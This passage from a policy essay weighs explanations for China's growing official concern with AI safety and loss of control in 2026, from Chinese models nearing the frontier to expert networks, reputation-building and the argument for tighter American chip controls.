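Lu attributes Beijing's new interest in safety to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones. The timing fits this explanation. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the July conference, and it ranked third on an international index, behind two Anthropic models. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. When a country's own companies make such tools, its government has to consider what happens if one goes wrong at home.

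Singer and Sheehan (2025) described a similar pattern a year earlier in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They found that Chinese policy cycles between control and growth, depending on how capable the country thinks it is and how its economy is doing.

The American case counts against this explanation. American companies were at the frontier throughout, but the Trump administration dropped safety in January 2025 and returned to it only after Mythos. Having the best models evidently does not by itself make a government worry about them. Being close to the frontier does not seem to make engineers worry either, since the Chinese laboratories closest to it gave loss of control little priority. Lu does not claim to know whether fear of the technology or the wish to reassure foreign customers mattered more.

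### Experts and reputation

Expert networks are another possible explanation, and they have a plausible route to the regulator. In late 2025 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. It warned of threats to "even human survival" and of losing control as AI approaches superintelligence. According to Concordia AI, the experts issued it through a forum that China's internet regulator organises. By September 2026 the regulator was itself warning about loss of control.

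Americans also presented their case about loss of control in person. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe doing so on a trip to China about two and a half months before Xi's speech.

But scientists had been saying much the same for more than two years before Xi's July speech. Expert networks help to explain why Chinese officials had the vocabulary ready, but not why they started using it more when they did. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is also closer to TC260's categories than to the scientists' joint statements, so it is not clear evidence that foreign experts influenced the wording. Haas would reply that leaders often turn to experts after a shock, and Mythos was a shock. In that case, both the experts and the new models mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

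Beijing also had reason to build its international reputation. On 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city. Xi then promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Lu points out that more than 200 prominent figures had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, and that China's leaders had good reason to show such people that they shared these concerns. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the Geneva talks of 2024 largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier climate talks.

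However, the governments Beijing was courting mostly wanted something other than safety. In submissions before a UN meeting on AI that July, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building up their own AI capacity. Warnings about loss of control were not an obvious way to win over Laos or Cuba. They could have impressed Western scientists and European customers, but that does not explain why Xi had privately warned the Politburo in January about technology getting out of control.

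### The case for pressure

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. His evidence includes the Chinese complaints in Geneva about chips. He also cites Chinese military strategists who believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms control.

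McGuire also thinks China has never had its own Cuban Missile Crisis. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing of substance before theirs, but agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban nine months after it. He would tighten chip controls until the American lead in AI grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, rather than wait for an AI disaster to prompt similar agreements. He thinks Chinese leaders would then be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on both countries, and would comply for fear of getting caught.

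Kimmel accepts many of the criticisms of Beijing but not the conclusion. He argues that both countries are exposed to terrorists with biological weapons, so they have reason to share information even if they agree on little else. Graylin objects that Chinese companies have already reorganised around the chip shortage, so each further restriction achieves less and loses more goodwill. McGuire answers that existing controls have many loopholes and that nobody has yet tried a strict version.

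Pressure could also make Chinese AI less safe in the meantime. If companies short of chips skimp on testing, tighter controls would reduce testing further. And if Singer and Sheehan are right about the cycles, a Chinese government that felt it was falling behind would probably relax its rules to help industry catch up. McGuire could accept this risk for the sake of a binding agreement later, but he would be relying on Chinese leaders' fear of the United States rather than of AI. Leaders who signed for that reason would have adapted rather than learned, and might abandon the agreement once China caught up.

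McGuire expects Beijing to take limits seriously when it is far behind, while Lu expects it to take safety more seriously as it catches up. Since May 2026, Chinese models have improved, Xi has spoken publicly about loss of control, and TC260 has published another version of its framework, so Lu's prediction better fits what officials say. McGuire's better fits what Beijing will sign, because it has agreed to a dialogue and a warning channel but to nothing that would slow its companies down. His view still doesn't easily explain why Chinese specialists wrote rules about loss of control for their own companies in 2025, when Washington was offering nothing in return.

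In July Arcesati suggested watching whether Xi's speech led to faster research on technical safety or to tighter control of the industry. The export controls three months later were an example of the second. A stronger sign of belief would be a rule requiring Moonshot or DeepSeek to prove they could keep a model under control before releasing it for download, because Beijing would risk losing foreign users it has worked hard to win.
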